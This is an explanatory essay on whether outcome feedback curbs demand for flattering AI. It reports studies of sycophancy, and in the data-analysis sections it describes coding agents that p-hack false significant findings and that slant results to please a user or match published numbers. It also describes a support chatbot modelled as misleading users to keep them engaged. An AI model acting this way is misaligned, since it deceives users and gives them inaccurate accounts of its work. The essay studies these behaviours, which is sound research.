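# Does Checking Results Reduce Users' Demand for Flattering AI?

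## The claim and the terms it uses

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are chat programs built on large language models, which learn to produce text from very large collections of it. Millions of people use them for work and, increasingly, for personal advice. The assistants often agree with users who are wrong, a tendency researchers call sycophancy and have found in assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, among others. Whether sycophancy lasts may depend on whether users can tell when it has misled them. Two invented cases show how much users' ability to tell can vary.

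A programmer runs a web shop that sometimes charges customers twice. She is sure the payment company is at fault and asks an assistant to help her work around it. The assistant agrees with her diagnosis and writes a patch. That evening her test order goes through twice again. The fault was in her own code, which sends the order twice when someone double-clicks the button. She has lost an afternoon, and she knows that the assistant endorsed a wrong diagnosis.

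A man writes to the same assistant about his sister. He missed her birthday dinner, she was cold on the phone, and he thinks she is being childish. The assistant tells him that his frustration makes sense and that he is entitled to some distance. Two months later they barely speak. A franker answer might have led him to apologize, but she might have stayed cold anyway. He can't go back and find out, and he remembers feeling understood by the assistant.

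The difference between these two people could affect which AI assistants exist in a few years. The argument is that programmers will reject flattering assistants, people with troubles will prefer them, and companies will respond to both groups, so flattery will become concentrated where nobody can check the answers. These steps sound plausible, but any of them could fail, and studies use some of the terms differently.

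### Sycophancy and its four forms

The word "sycophancy" came into AI research as a comparison with people. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces it to the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who in 2021 described sycophants as people who will do whatever makes you happy in the short term, regardless of the later consequences. From here on, sycophancy means an assistant's tendency to agree with, praise or validate a user more than the facts or merits warrant. An assistant that agrees with a correct user or praises a good poem is therefore not being sycophantic.

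The simplest form of sycophancy is agreeing with a false statement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five AI assistants factual questions, adding that the user thought a particular answer was right but wasn't sure. When that answer was wrong, accuracy fell by up to 27%. They also asked for analyses of famous poems while naming the wrong poet. Assistants that could identify John Donne as the author of "Song" when asked directly went along with a user who credited it to Sylvia Plath. An agreeable error is a wrong answer that an assistant gives because it matches what the user already believes or wants. A candid assistant corrects the user instead.

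Sometimes the assistant gives a correct answer and then abandons it under pushback. When Sharma and colleagues replied to answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. That model is long obsolete, but newer models still behave this way. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, put mathematical and medical questions to three small open models and then argued with the answers in four escalating steps, ending with citations. The finished models abandoned correct answers for wrong ones at rates between 43% and 68%. The researchers kept these cases apart from the desirable ones, where pushback moved a model from a wrong answer to a right one.

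Inflated praise of the user's work is harder to identify, because someone has to judge how good the work is. Sharma and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for feedback on the same mathematical solutions, arguments and poems, changing only a line in which the user claimed to like or dislike the piece, or to have written it or not. That line had no bearing on the quality of the work, but feedback was more positive when the user claimed to like or have written the piece and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it.

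The man with the sister encountered the last form, validation of the user's conduct. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, call it social sycophancy. They point out that it can even involve contradicting the user, as when someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the assistant disagrees, which is what the person hoped to hear. To measure it, they took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and strangers vote on who was at fault, using only posts where the verdict had gone against the writer. Eleven models cleared the writer in 51% of cases on average. This standard is less objective than those in the other tests, because a forum's verdict is an opinion shaped by a particular culture, but no more objective standard exists for quarrels. Cheng and colleagues note that, for the same reason,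 neither users nor developers can easily judge a single reply of this sort.

Some behavior that looks like the last two forms is not a fault. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) separates substantive sycophancy, where the model shifts its judgment to suit the user, from social sycophancy, which covers praise, validation and indirectness. Researchers broadly agree that the substantive kind is bad, but whether the social kind is bad depends on the occasion, since few people want blunt criticism while they are grieving. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) adds that researchers have not clearly distinguished sycophancy from personalization, the ordinary practice of fitting answers to the person asking. So an experiment on warm language tells us little about wrong answers, even when studies of both have "sycophancy" in their titles.

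### How training can reward agreement

Developers build an assistant in stages. A model first learns to predict text. It then learns from example answers that people or other models have written, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. After that usually comes preference training, which pushes the model toward answers that people, or a model of people's judgments, rate higher. The usual recipe starts with pairs. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. A separate model, the reward model, learns to give every answer $y$ a score $r(y)$ such that the difference between two scores predicts the choice:

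$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The assistant is then trained to produce high-scoring answers without straying too far from its original behavior. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that, in the ideal case, the new probability of an answer $y$ is proportional to its old probability times $e^{\beta r(y)}$, where $r(y)$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favors high-scoring answers.

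For example, suppose a user has said something false and the model is equally likely to agree or correct them. Raters prefer the agreeing reply six times in ten. The score gap is then about 0.41, and training multiplies the odds of agreement by $1.5^{\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, the model agrees 60% of the time, matching the raters. With $\beta = 5$, it agrees 88% of the time, a much stronger preference than the raters have. If raters had instead preferred the correction six times in ten, $\beta = 5$ would have cut agreement to 12%. The result also depends on how often the model agreed before training. With the original ratings and $\beta = 5$, a model that started at 1% would end up at about 7%.

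So preference training amplifies whichever way the raters lean, which mathematically need not be toward agreement. In practice, raters do seem to lean somewhat toward agreement. Sharma and colleagues found that matching the user's views was one of the better predictors of which answer people chose, though truthfulness also counted. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favor the reply that feels more supportive, or may simply share the user's mistake. They conjecture that shared mistakes have the strongest effect when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, as when a user clicks a thumbs-up button in a chat window.

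AI models are trained on more than whether people like their answers. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says it also rewards correctness, helpfulness and safety. For some tasks, developers can use an automated checker, a program such as a test suite that scores answers regardless of whether anyone likes them. The patch for the double charge would fail a decent test however pleasantly the assistant explained it, but no test suite exists for the advice about the sister.

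### Level, demand and selection

Three things get mixed up in discussions of flattering AI. The level of sycophancy is how sycophantic the models are, which researchers can measure with the tests above, without real users. Demand for sycophancy is users' tendency to choose, return to or rate highly an assistant because it is sycophantic. People also return to a flattering assistant because it is fast, free or already open in a tab, and that isn't demand for sycophancy. Selection is the process by which some assistants or traits spread because users, ratings or training favor them.

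A model's flattery doesn't prove that users want it, since it might come from the example answers used to train the model. Even if users do want flattery, companies won't necessarily supply more of it, because they can overrule what users reward.

The level of sycophancy in AI models can be high without users wanting more of it. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants decisions ranging from stock-market forecasts to sharing money with a stranger, and let some of them talk to a chatbot first. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by a sensible measure, because it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration if that consideration supported what the person was already inclined to do. A version instructed to be more sycophantic had a 59-point gap. Participants found that version less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less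 willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 54 other models and found no clear rise in sycophancy over time. They don't conclude that people dislike flattery, since existing models may already be about as sycophantic as people like.

Demand also depends on the alternative to the flattering assistant. In their live-chat experiment, Cheng and colleagues compared a validating assistant with one they had instructed to treat the user's conduct as unjustified. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, compared theirs with an assistant that took no side. A preference for the validating assistant is much weaker evidence of demand for sycophancy when the alternative blames the user than when it takes no side.

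### The argument in four premises

Outcome feedback is evidence from the world, independent of the assistant, that shows whether its answer was right, such as the second charge on the programmer's test order. A checkable task is one whose result the user can test easily, soon and reliably, and some tasks are more checkable than others.

1. Users working on checkable tasks receive outcome feedback.
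2. They trace bad results to the assistant's answer and turn away from assistants that make agreeable errors.
3. People who seek advice or emotional support get no such feedback, and they like validation.
4. Users' reactions shape which models companies build and which models survive.

Therefore selection for flattery concentrates where checking is hard and feelings run high.

Cheng and colleagues argue for much of premises 3 and 4. They say that people rate validating answers higher, that training follows those ratings, and that developers have little reason to interfere with something that keeps users coming back. The contrast with checkable work turns this general worry into a prediction about where the flattery will end up.

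Premise 1 could be false, even though it looks almost true by definition, because users may not check the results they could check. Usage records would count against it if they showed programmers accepting most code without running it, or analysts pasting figures into slides without checking them. It would also weaken the premise if errors typically surfaced months later and someone other than the user found them.

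A failure may not lead a user to change assistants, because that step depends on attribution, meaning whether the user blames the assistant's answer for the bad result or blames something else. The programmer might blame her own vague description, or decide that such failures are normal for payment systems. A good test would show people the failure and then let them choose between the assistant that had agreed with them and a candid one. If they went back to the agreeable one as often as people who never saw the result, premise 2 would be false, even if they were annoyed at the time.

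Either of the two claims in premise 3 could be false. Advice seekers may get more feedback than the argument allows, for example from a sister who says what she thinks or a friend who reads the chat and disapproves. They also may not want validation once they recognize it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who noticed the flattery, tried to switch it off, and gave up on AI for emotional matters. This second claim fails only if such users are common, or if most advice seekers would take a fair alternative when offered one.

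The strongest evidence against premise 4 would be sycophancy that doesn't change when user ratings change, or that existed before any ratings were collected. Yang and colleagues report something close to the latter in their three open models, where most of the sycophancy was present before preference training began. Automated checkers create a separate problem. If developers train coding models against test suites, agreeable errors in code could become rarer even if no programmer had turned away from a flattering assistant. A finding that assistants flatter less about code than about quarrels would therefore fit the conclusion without being evidence for or against premises 1 and 2.

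The argument also assumes, though none of the four premises states it, that a model can become more flattering about families while staying strict about code. Otherwise flattery could not concentrate in one place, because the programmer and the brother use the same assistant. If sycophancy were a single trait, pressure from advice seekers would make the assistant more flattering to the programmer, or her complaints would make it franker with the brother. Measurements by Yang and colleagues suggest that it is not a single trait. In Tülu 3, one of their models, supervised fine-tuning lowered the rate of abandoning correct answers from 59% to 51%, while the score for social sycophancy rose from 47.5% to 74.5%. The other two models moved in the same two directions between the same stages. The comparison is rough, because all three models are small and a model that has only learned to predict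 text produces many garbled answers. The changes also came from developers' choice of example answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether users' reactions could separate the two kinds of sycophancy in the same way.

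## What makes an answer checkable

Premise 1 is that users working on checkable tasks receive outcome feedback. How much this matters depends on how many tasks are checkable. Topic is a poor guide to that, although people tend to treat code and data as checkable and advice and emotional support as not. Many answers about code are never tested, and some advice is tested within a day.

### What a good check needs

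The programmer's test order was a very good check. It took her a minute and a refund, and she had the result the same evening. Correct code almost never charges a customer twice, so the second charge was strong evidence of a bug. The patch was the only thing she had changed, so it was the likely cause. She also learned of the failure from the payment system rather than from the assistant.

Any one of these advantages can be missing while the others are present. Effort is the time, money and skill a user must spend to find out whether an answer was right. Delay is the time between relying on the answer and seeing the result. Noise is how much chance makes good answers end badly and bad answers end well. Attribution becomes harder as more things besides the answer could have caused the result. Independence depends on where the evidence comes from. A bank statement is better evidence than a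 result that the assistant chose or wrote up itself.

Noise is the easiest of these to underestimate, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a wrong patch fails the test order 95% of the time and a right one fails 1% of the time. One failure then multiplies the odds that the patch was wrong by 95. Suppose also that flattering advice about a quarrel ends in estrangement 55% of the time and frank advice 40% of the time. One estrangement then multiplies the odds that the advice was bad by only about 1.4. The man with the sister would need fifteen such quarrels, all ending in estrangement, to be as sure about his advice as the programmer is about the patch after one failed order.

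Doing well in four of these respects doesn't make up for failing in the fifth. A fast, cheap and clear test is of little use if the assistant built its own mistake into it, and so is an impartial verdict that arrives ten years late.

### Goods that buyers cannot judge

Economists have long classified goods by whether and when buyers can judge their quality. Phillip Nelson's "Information and Consumer Behavior" (1970) separates qualities that a buyer can judge by inspection, such as the style of a dress, from qualities that she can judge only by using the product, such as the taste of canned tuna. Economists now speak of search goods and experience goods. Michael Darby and Edi Karni's "Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud" (1973) adds credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after use. Its example is the removal of an appendix, after which a patient feels the same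 whether the appendix was healthy or diseased.

One reply from an assistant can have all of these qualities. Users see at once whether it is warm and fluent, and they find out whether the patch works by running it. They may never find out whether the man should have apologized to his sister, much as a patient may never learn whether his appendix needed to come out. This gives flattery an advantage, because the user enjoys it immediately, while the harm comes later or goes unnoticed. The comparison with repairs is imperfect, because Darby and Karni worried about sellers who both diagnose the problem and sell the repair, and so profit from finding more to repair. An assistant's developer earns nothing directly from telling the man he is right, and gains only if he rates the answer well or comes back.

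Darby and Karni also saw that most credence goods are expensive rather than impossible to judge, since a pathologist can examine the appendix. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, make that expense the center of a theory of AI adoption. They compare the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing gets cheaper, with the cost of verifying the output, which human time and slow feedback keep high. They say AI spread first where people could verify output in seconds, such as in chat, images and short bursts of code. They expect firms to use output unverified where automation is cheap and verification is unaffordable. Their argument is theoretical, and chat is an odd example because people can tell in seconds whether a reply is readable and friendly, but for many questions they can't tell whether it is right.

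The time and effort of checking also explain why users might skip checks they are able to make. A check is worthwhile only if the chance of an error, multiplied by the loss the check would prevent, outweighs that time and effort. If 5% of an assistant's figures are wrong and an unnoticed error wastes two hours, a check that always catches the error is worth making only if it takes less than six minutes. If the assistant improves until only 1% are wrong, that limit falls to just over a minute. A sensible user therefore checks a better assistant less, so the remaining errors, including agreeable ones, are more likely to go unnoticed. Premise 1 could become weaker as assistants improve, even if the tasks stay the same.

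### Learning whom to trust

Users wouldn't have to check every answer if experience taught them when the assistant is reliable. In "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" (2009), Daniel Kahneman, who documented errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied how firefighters make good decisions quickly, agreed that people learn from experience only when the environment is regular enough to predict and they have long practice in it with quick, clear feedback. Firefighting comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, but picking individual stocks does not, however many years someone does it. Kahneman and Klein also agreed that people can feel confident without having the skill to justify it.

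Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment on financial and social decisions contains a small example of the last point. On tasks with a correct answer, talking to the ordinary chatbot raised participants' confidence in their choices by 0.14 standard deviations. Some of the added confidence was justified, since their accuracy on these tasks also rose by 0.12 standard deviations. But confidence rose almost as much, by 0.12 standard deviations, on tasks without a correct answer, where participants could not have checked whether they had chosen well.

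"The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments" (2015), by Robin Hogarth, Tomás Lejarraga and Emre Soyer, compares the setting in which people learn something with the setting in which they apply it. An environment is kind when the two match and wicked when they don't. A programmer who has run a hundred of the assistant's patches has good evidence about the quality of its patches. If she then trusts its opinion of her database design, she is applying what she learned from quick tests to a question that no quick test covers.

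People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Hogarth's earlier book *Educating Intuition* describes a physician who predicted typhoid by feeling patients' tongues. His predictions kept coming true because his unwashed hands were spreading the disease. The man with the sister could make a similar mistake. If he keeps his distance, as the assistant suggested, and she becomes colder in response, he might take her coldness as proof that she was childish all along.

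### Coding and advice are both mixed

For a user without special training, seven common requests compare roughly as follows. The entries are judgments and not measurements.

| Request | Cost of the check | Delay | Noise | Attribution | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a syntax error | Seconds | None | Almost none | Clear | High: the computer rejects bad code |
| Write code that hides a security flaw | High: needs a specialist | Months, or forever | High: most flaws never meet an attacker | Difficult in a large system | High if an outsider looks, low if the assistant reviews its own code |
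| Judge a software design | High: needs an experienced colleague | Months or years | High | Difficult: staff and requirements change too | Depends on asking someone else |
| Run a data analysis that tests the wrong thing | High: needs a statistician or new data | Years, or forever | High | Difficult | Low if the assistant picks the test and writes the summary |
| Answer a tax question | Low if official guidance covers it | Minutes, or years if the user waits for an audit | High without a lookup: most returns escape audit | Clear if the tax office names the item | High |
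| Explain a symptom | A doctor's visit | Days or weeks | High: many complaints clear up anyway | Moderate | High if a doctor examines the patient |
| Advise on a breakup | No full check at any price | Months or years | Very high: it happens once | Very difficult | Low: friends often hear one side |

Coding requests vary widely in how easily users can check the answers. Praise for a software design is closer to praise for a poem than to a corrected syntax error, because the design may look fine until the company has ten times as many customers and half the original team has left. Advice requests vary nearly as much. Someone who asks whether a home office is deductible can often check the answer on a government web page. If checkability drives the process, assistants should end up flattering people more about their software designs than about their tax deductions, which is the opposite of what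 a simple split between coding and advice would predict.

The same answer can also be checkable for one person and not for another. Suppose an assistant writes a login page that pastes whatever visitors type directly into a database command. The page works in every ordinary test, so a beginner would not suspect a problem. But an attacker could type a fragment of a command into the name field and read the customer list. A security engineer would see the flaw by reading one line, so the code is a search good for the engineer and a credence good for the beginner. Accountants have a similar advantage with tax answers, as do doctors with answers about symptoms. No profession, however, can know for certain how someone's sister would have reacted to an apology.

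The supply of expertise can also change. Catalini and colleagues argue that people acquire expertise by doing routine work, so automating entry-level jobs leaves fewer people in the next generation able to check answers. This is a prediction from their model, and it would take years to show up in data.

### The analysis that runs and misleads

Data work looks more checkable than it is. A user can tell when an analysis program crashes, but when it prints a number, she knows only that it ran. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), AI agents wrote research papers and a reviewer reran the analysis in each first draft. Every reported number came out the same, yet four of the five drafts needed major revision, mostly because of how the agents had interpreted the numbers. In one, the agent claimed an improvement from a new kind of input data even though scrambled versions of that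 data had produced changes just as large. The agent had written a rule for that situation in advance but didn't apply it.

A result can also mislead because it was picked from many tests. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the chance of getting a result at least that strong if there were no real effect, so one test on data with no effect should come out significant 5% of the time. Someone who runs many tests and reports the best one will get a significant result far more often. Statisticians call this p-hacking when the report leaves out the other tests.

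Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, measured how often coding agents, which write and run programs on their own, do this. They simulated 100 datasets from an imaginary employment program with 2,000 participants, half of them enrolled at random. The data covered nine outcomes, including earnings, debt and health, at six and twelve months, and the program had no effect on any of them. The researchers asked the agent for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate a team's next study, and also encouraged it to discuss the exploratory nature of the result.

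Among four leading agents, the share of reports containing a significant finding ranged from 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 98% for GPT-6-Luna (97 of 99 usable datasets). GPT-6.1-Sol reported one 88% of the time. Even a small search can produce a significant finding by chance. Nine outcomes at two dates make 18 tests, and if these were independent, at least one would be significant with probability $1 - 0.95^{18}$, or about 60%. The agents could also choose subgroups and control variables.

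When the researchers ran Luna's finished programs on fresh data with no effect, the programs produced significant results only about 5% of the time, as they should. The code contained no error that a reader could find. The false finding came from choosing the analysis after looking at the data, and rerunning the code on the same data would reproduce it every time.

A check does exist, because unlike a human analyst an agent can start again with no memory of its earlier choice. Gunsilius and colleagues reran the agent on small samples of the data and recorded how often it picked the same analysis. If its choice doesn't depend on the results, it should pick that analysis equally often whether or not the result looks good. The correction multiplies the reported p-value by

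$$\lambda = \frac{P(\text{agent picks the analysis} \mid \text{the result looks at least as favorable})}{P(\text{agent picks the analysis})}$$

For Luna, the median $\lambda$ was 19, so a reported p-value of 0.01 would become 0.19. Correction with 640 reruns per result reduced the rate of false findings to 5.1%. With 240 reruns, the check detected a true rise in employment of 6.2 percentage points in only 49.5% of datasets, while a test fixed in advance would have detected it in 78.8%. A manager who wants a chart by Friday will not run this check, and a researcher may not learn whether a finding is true until somebody repeats the study.

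How far this counts as sycophancy depends on the request. The documentation of *p-hacking-skills*, a software package for auditing such searches, describes an experiment in which Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) ran 640 sessions with two agents, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex, on four published papers that had found no effect. Both agents refused an open request for significant results and called it misconduct, but they complied when the researchers asked for an "upper-bound" estimate and told them to report the most significant alternative. The agents in the employment simulation had only a hint of what the team wanted, rather than an instruction, so their results are closer to agreeable errors.

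User pressure doesn't affect every model in the same way. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports that agents playing people with different political views reached opposite conclusions from the same data, and that neither AI nor human reviewers found major errors in their methods. Each analysis looked acceptable by itself, so even expert readers would have had trouble. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration part of that work. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 agents playing opponents of immigration found that immigration significantly reduced support for welfare, while 9 of 19 playing supporters found a significant increase. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its role. But Luna also found something significant in nearly every empty dataset, so a model's resistance to one kind of pressure is little evidence that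 it will resist another.

### When the assistant supplies the evidence

If the programmer had asked the assistant to test its own patch, it would probably have simulated a duplicate from the payment company, because it had accepted her theory that the company was sending them. The patch would have passed without anyone testing a double-click on the button. If a wrong patch passes such a test 90% of the time and a right one 99% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds that the patch is right by only 1.1. Catalini and colleagues warn of the same problem on a larger scale, when firms use AI to verify AI and both have the same blind spots.

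Part of the remedy is to bring in information that the assistant didn't choose. *Specification Grounding and the +38-Point Test Gap* (2026), a blog post about OpenAI's coding tool Codex, describes an experiment by Haeri and Ghelichi in which a model wrote tests for other models' code. The researchers varied one line of its instructions, giving it either an itemized list of the rules the code had to obey or a general reminder to test unusual cases. According to the post, the content of the instructions mattered more than the number of tests, and tests written without a list of rules often look thorough but miss less obvious cases. Developers who use tests to check work automatically during training face the same problem.

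Summaries need the same caution as tests. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), researchers told agents to choose, among defensible approaches, the result closest to a hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates barely moved, and the rise in the share significantly below zero, from 18.7% to 26.0%, was within the margin of error. But Claude Code's written verdict on the hypothesis flipped. A user who read only that conclusion would have been misled, though relying on the numbers would have been fairly safe.

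Even a deliberate check can lose its independence. Rerunning a published study's code is a standard way to test the study. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) considers a supervisor who asks an agent to ensure that the reproduction "aligns with the published findings". Suppose the code gives an effect of 0.12 but the study reported 0.18. An agent that takes the request literally could change the sample or the control variables until it gets 0.18, and the supervisor would count this as a successful replication.

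All these cases involve a false or slanted result. But *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that an assistant can mislead people using only true examples. The study adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule, which was that all three numbers are even. Many people guess something narrower, such as "each number goes up by two". A sycophantic assistant can offer 8-10-12, which fits both the real rule and the wrong guess, so the participant learns nothing and feels that the guess was confirmed.

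Batista and Griffiths first proved that this would mislead even a perfect reasoner who didn't know how the assistant chose its examples. Write $p(h \mid d_0)$ for her belief in a hypothesis $h$ after the first clue $d_0$. She states a guess drawn from those beliefs, the assistant picks an example $d_1$ that the guess predicts, and she treats the example as a fresh fact about the world. Averaged over the guesses she might state and the examples that might follow,

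$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\,\right] = p(h \mid d_0)$$

A user sees the examples exactly as often as she already expects to, so on average they can't bring her closer to the truth. But an individual user who keeps receiving examples of her own guess becomes steadily more confident in it.

The researchers then gave the puzzle to 557 people, who worked with versions of GPT-5.1 over three rounds. Of those who saw random sets of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those using the ordinary chatbot and 8.4% of those using a version instructed to confirm their guesses. Confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100 with the ordinary chatbot and by 9.5 with the confirming one, but fell by 56.8 among those who saw random examples. About 16% of this group never gave a final confidence rating, so the fall was measured only among the rest.

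A version that deliberately offered examples against the user's guess had a success rate of 14.1%, higher than the confirming version's, but the difference could have been chance. A version told to praise people warmly, with no instruction about examples, had a success rate of 11.8%, no worse than the ordinary chatbot's. In this puzzle, the choice of examples seems to have mattered more than the praise.

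The puzzle was short and had no stakes, and participants couldn't test their own numbers, unlike in Wason's original version. The programmer can run her own test by placing an order, double-clicking the button and looking at her bank account. But if she lets the assistant write the patch, choose the test and summarize the result, she is in much the same position as the people who saw 8-10-12, even though she is working on code.

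## A model of when users abandon a flattering assistant

Suppose the programmer does run her own test and learns that the assistant agreed with a wrong diagnosis. Whether she stops using it depends partly on what she got from its agreement. People return to agreeable assistants for two reasons, and outcome feedback can remove one but only outweigh the other.

### Taste and inference

Some people like being validated. The man who missed his sister's dinner felt better when the assistant took his side, and he might have felt better even knowing that it takes most people's side. Cheng and colleagues say people return because they like to think of themselves as generous and moral, and like others to think so too, so they are drawn to conversations that support this view.

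The programmer may have no such taste and still prefer an assistant that agrees with her. She already thinks the payment company is at fault, so an assistant that reaches the same conclusion looks competent to her, and one that blames her code seems to have missed something. She prefers the first assistant because she infers that it is better, which is reasonable given what she believes.

*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) bases a theory of slanted news on this inference. In its model, some newspapers know the truth and print it, while others have imperfect evidence and decide what to print. Readers want accurate news but can't tell which kind of newspaper they are reading. The less informed newspapers slant their stories toward what readers already believe, because readers expect a well-informed newspaper to confirm those beliefs most of the time.

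The same thing can happen with assistants, as some invented numbers show. The programmer thinks there is a 70% chance that the payment company is at fault. Half of all assistants are experts that always find the true cause and name it. The other half are ordinary. Their evidence points to the true cause 80% of the time, and she expects them to report it honestly. An expert will agree with her 70% of the time, and an ordinary assistant will agree $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 62\%$ of the time. By Bayes' rule,

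$$P(\text{expert} \mid \text{agrees}) = \frac{0.70}{0.70 + 0.62} \approx 53\%, \qquad P(\text{expert} \mid \text{disagrees}) = \frac{0.30}{0.30 + 0.38} \approx 44\%$$

She started at 50%, so agreement raises her opinion of an assistant and disagreement lowers it, even though she wants only the truth. If an ordinary assistant's evidence points to her code, her code is the more likely culprit, at 63%. But the assistant's reputation with her will be 44% if it answers honestly and 53% if it answers falsely. The assistant doesn't have to plan to agree with her, because a developer that keeps whichever version users trust more will end up with the version that agrees.

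Outcome feedback reverses the incentive. If the user always learns the true cause, an assistant that was right has a 56% chance of being an expert, and one that was wrong has no chance, since experts never err. An ordinary assistant with evidence against her code then has an average reputation of 35% if it is honest and only 20% if it agrees with her. Honesty gives it the better reputation as long as she learns the cause in more than 38% of cases.

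Without feedback, a user who knows about the slant will discount agreement, which limits the slant. In this example, it settles where ordinary assistants hide about a fifth of their unwelcome findings. They then agree with users 70% of the time, as often as experts do. The user misses some true warnings, and the ordinary assistants gain nothing, because their average reputation is 50% with or without the slant. Gentzkow and Shapiro also describe how bias can appear even though it makes everyone in the market worse off.

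Their model predicts less bias where readers get independent evidence of the truth, and they report supporting evidence from news markets. They also argue that competition between independently owned newspapers can reduce bias, since one newspaper's report can expose bias in another's. This argument applies less well to assistants, because two companies that train on ratings from similar people may produce assistants with the same bias. The programmer who asks both could then get the same wrong diagnosis from each.

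Taste and inference are hard to tell apart in ratings. In both of their experiments, Cheng and colleagues found that participants rated the quality of validating replies 9% higher, which they might have done because they enjoyed the replies or because they thought them perceptive. Showing people how things turned out would help separate the two, because a preference based on inference should disappear once they learn that the assistant was wrong, while a taste could persist.

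A user can also learn that assistants in general tend to flatter. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a conversation in which the user states an opinion each round and the chatbot replies with a piece of evidence. With some fixed probability, the chatbot picks whatever evidence will most increase her belief in what she just said, whether or not it is true. A user who doesn't know this takes every reply at face value. The paper also models an informed user, who has to work out both the truth and how often the chatbot flatters her.

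Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time when candid, but agrees automatically in half of its replies. The informed user should give its agreement little weight, because it multiplies the odds that she is right by only 1.7, compared with 9 for an assistant that is always candid. She should take its disagreement as seriously as she would an always-candid assistant's, because automatic replies never disagree, so disagreement still multiplies the odds that she is wrong by 9.

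### When users have evidence of their own

Users seem easiest to mislead when they seek emotional support, but they do know something about how they feel. *Sweet Little Lies* (Pahuja, Guo and Syed, 2026) models a support chatbot whose developer wants users to keep talking. The user is either struggling or fine, and stays only if she thinks it likely enough that she is struggling. The developer does best if the chatbot always tells struggling users that they are struggling, and sometimes tells users who are fine the same thing.

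For example, say 30% of users are struggling and a user stays if she thinks the chance is at least 50%. Without a chatbot message, nobody stays. The best policy gives the false message to 43% of the users who are fine, just few enough that the message remains believable, and 60% of all users stay. Now give users a private sense of their own state that is right 80% of the time. To convince even the users who feel fine, the chatbot can mislead only 11% of those who are fine, and 37.5% of users stay. With perfect self-knowledge, deception becomes impossible. (The paper's formula for the share who stay falls toward zero in that case, but this is a slip in the algebra, since the 30% who really are struggling would still stay.)

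Self-knowledge thus works like the independent evidence in the newspaper model, but it protects people less than the paper suggests. In the example, 38% of users feel bad, rightly or wrongly, and would stay if the chatbot told every user that they were struggling. That is slightly more than 37.5%, so the developer would do better to give up on the users who feel fine and mislead the rest freely. Self-knowledge also answers only some questions. The man knows how he feels about his sister, but that doesn't tell him whether he owed her an apology.

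### Market share over time

The models so far describe what a rational user should believe, but users also switch assistants because of how satisfied they are or what friends recommend. A replicator equation, from evolutionary biology, describes this sort of change. Each type's share grows in proportion to how much better it does than the average. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies the equation to users and developers of AI, on the assumption that people copy others who are doing better.

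This illustrative version has two assistants that differ only when the user is wrong. One agrees with her and the other corrects her. Let $x$ be the flattering assistant's market share and $m$ the share of queries in which users are wrong. On those queries, agreement gives the user pleasure $v$ and the error causes her a loss $L$. The loss counts against the assistant only if she notices the error and attributes it to the assistant, which happens with probability $q$.

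If $b$ is what either assistant is worth on everything else, users' satisfaction with each is

$$f_{\text{flattering}} = b + m(v - qL), \qquad f_{\text{candid}} = b$$

The average is $b + xm(v - qL)$. Subtracting it from the flattering assistant's satisfaction and multiplying by $x$ gives

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)\,m\,(v - qL)$$

The flattering assistant therefore gains users only if $q$ is below $v/L$. The share of wrong queries, $m$, affects how fast the number of users changes but not whether it rises or falls.

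With $m = 0.2$, $v = 1$ and $L = 5$, the threshold for $q$ is 0.2. If a flattering assistant starts with half the market, its share after ten periods is about 0.25% for a checkable task with $q = 0.8$, and about 82% with $q = 0.05$, which might describe advice about a quarrel. The users who choose it in the second case are not better off. Each agreeable error gives them 1 unit of pleasure and a loss of 5, but they blame the assistant for only 0.25 units of that loss.

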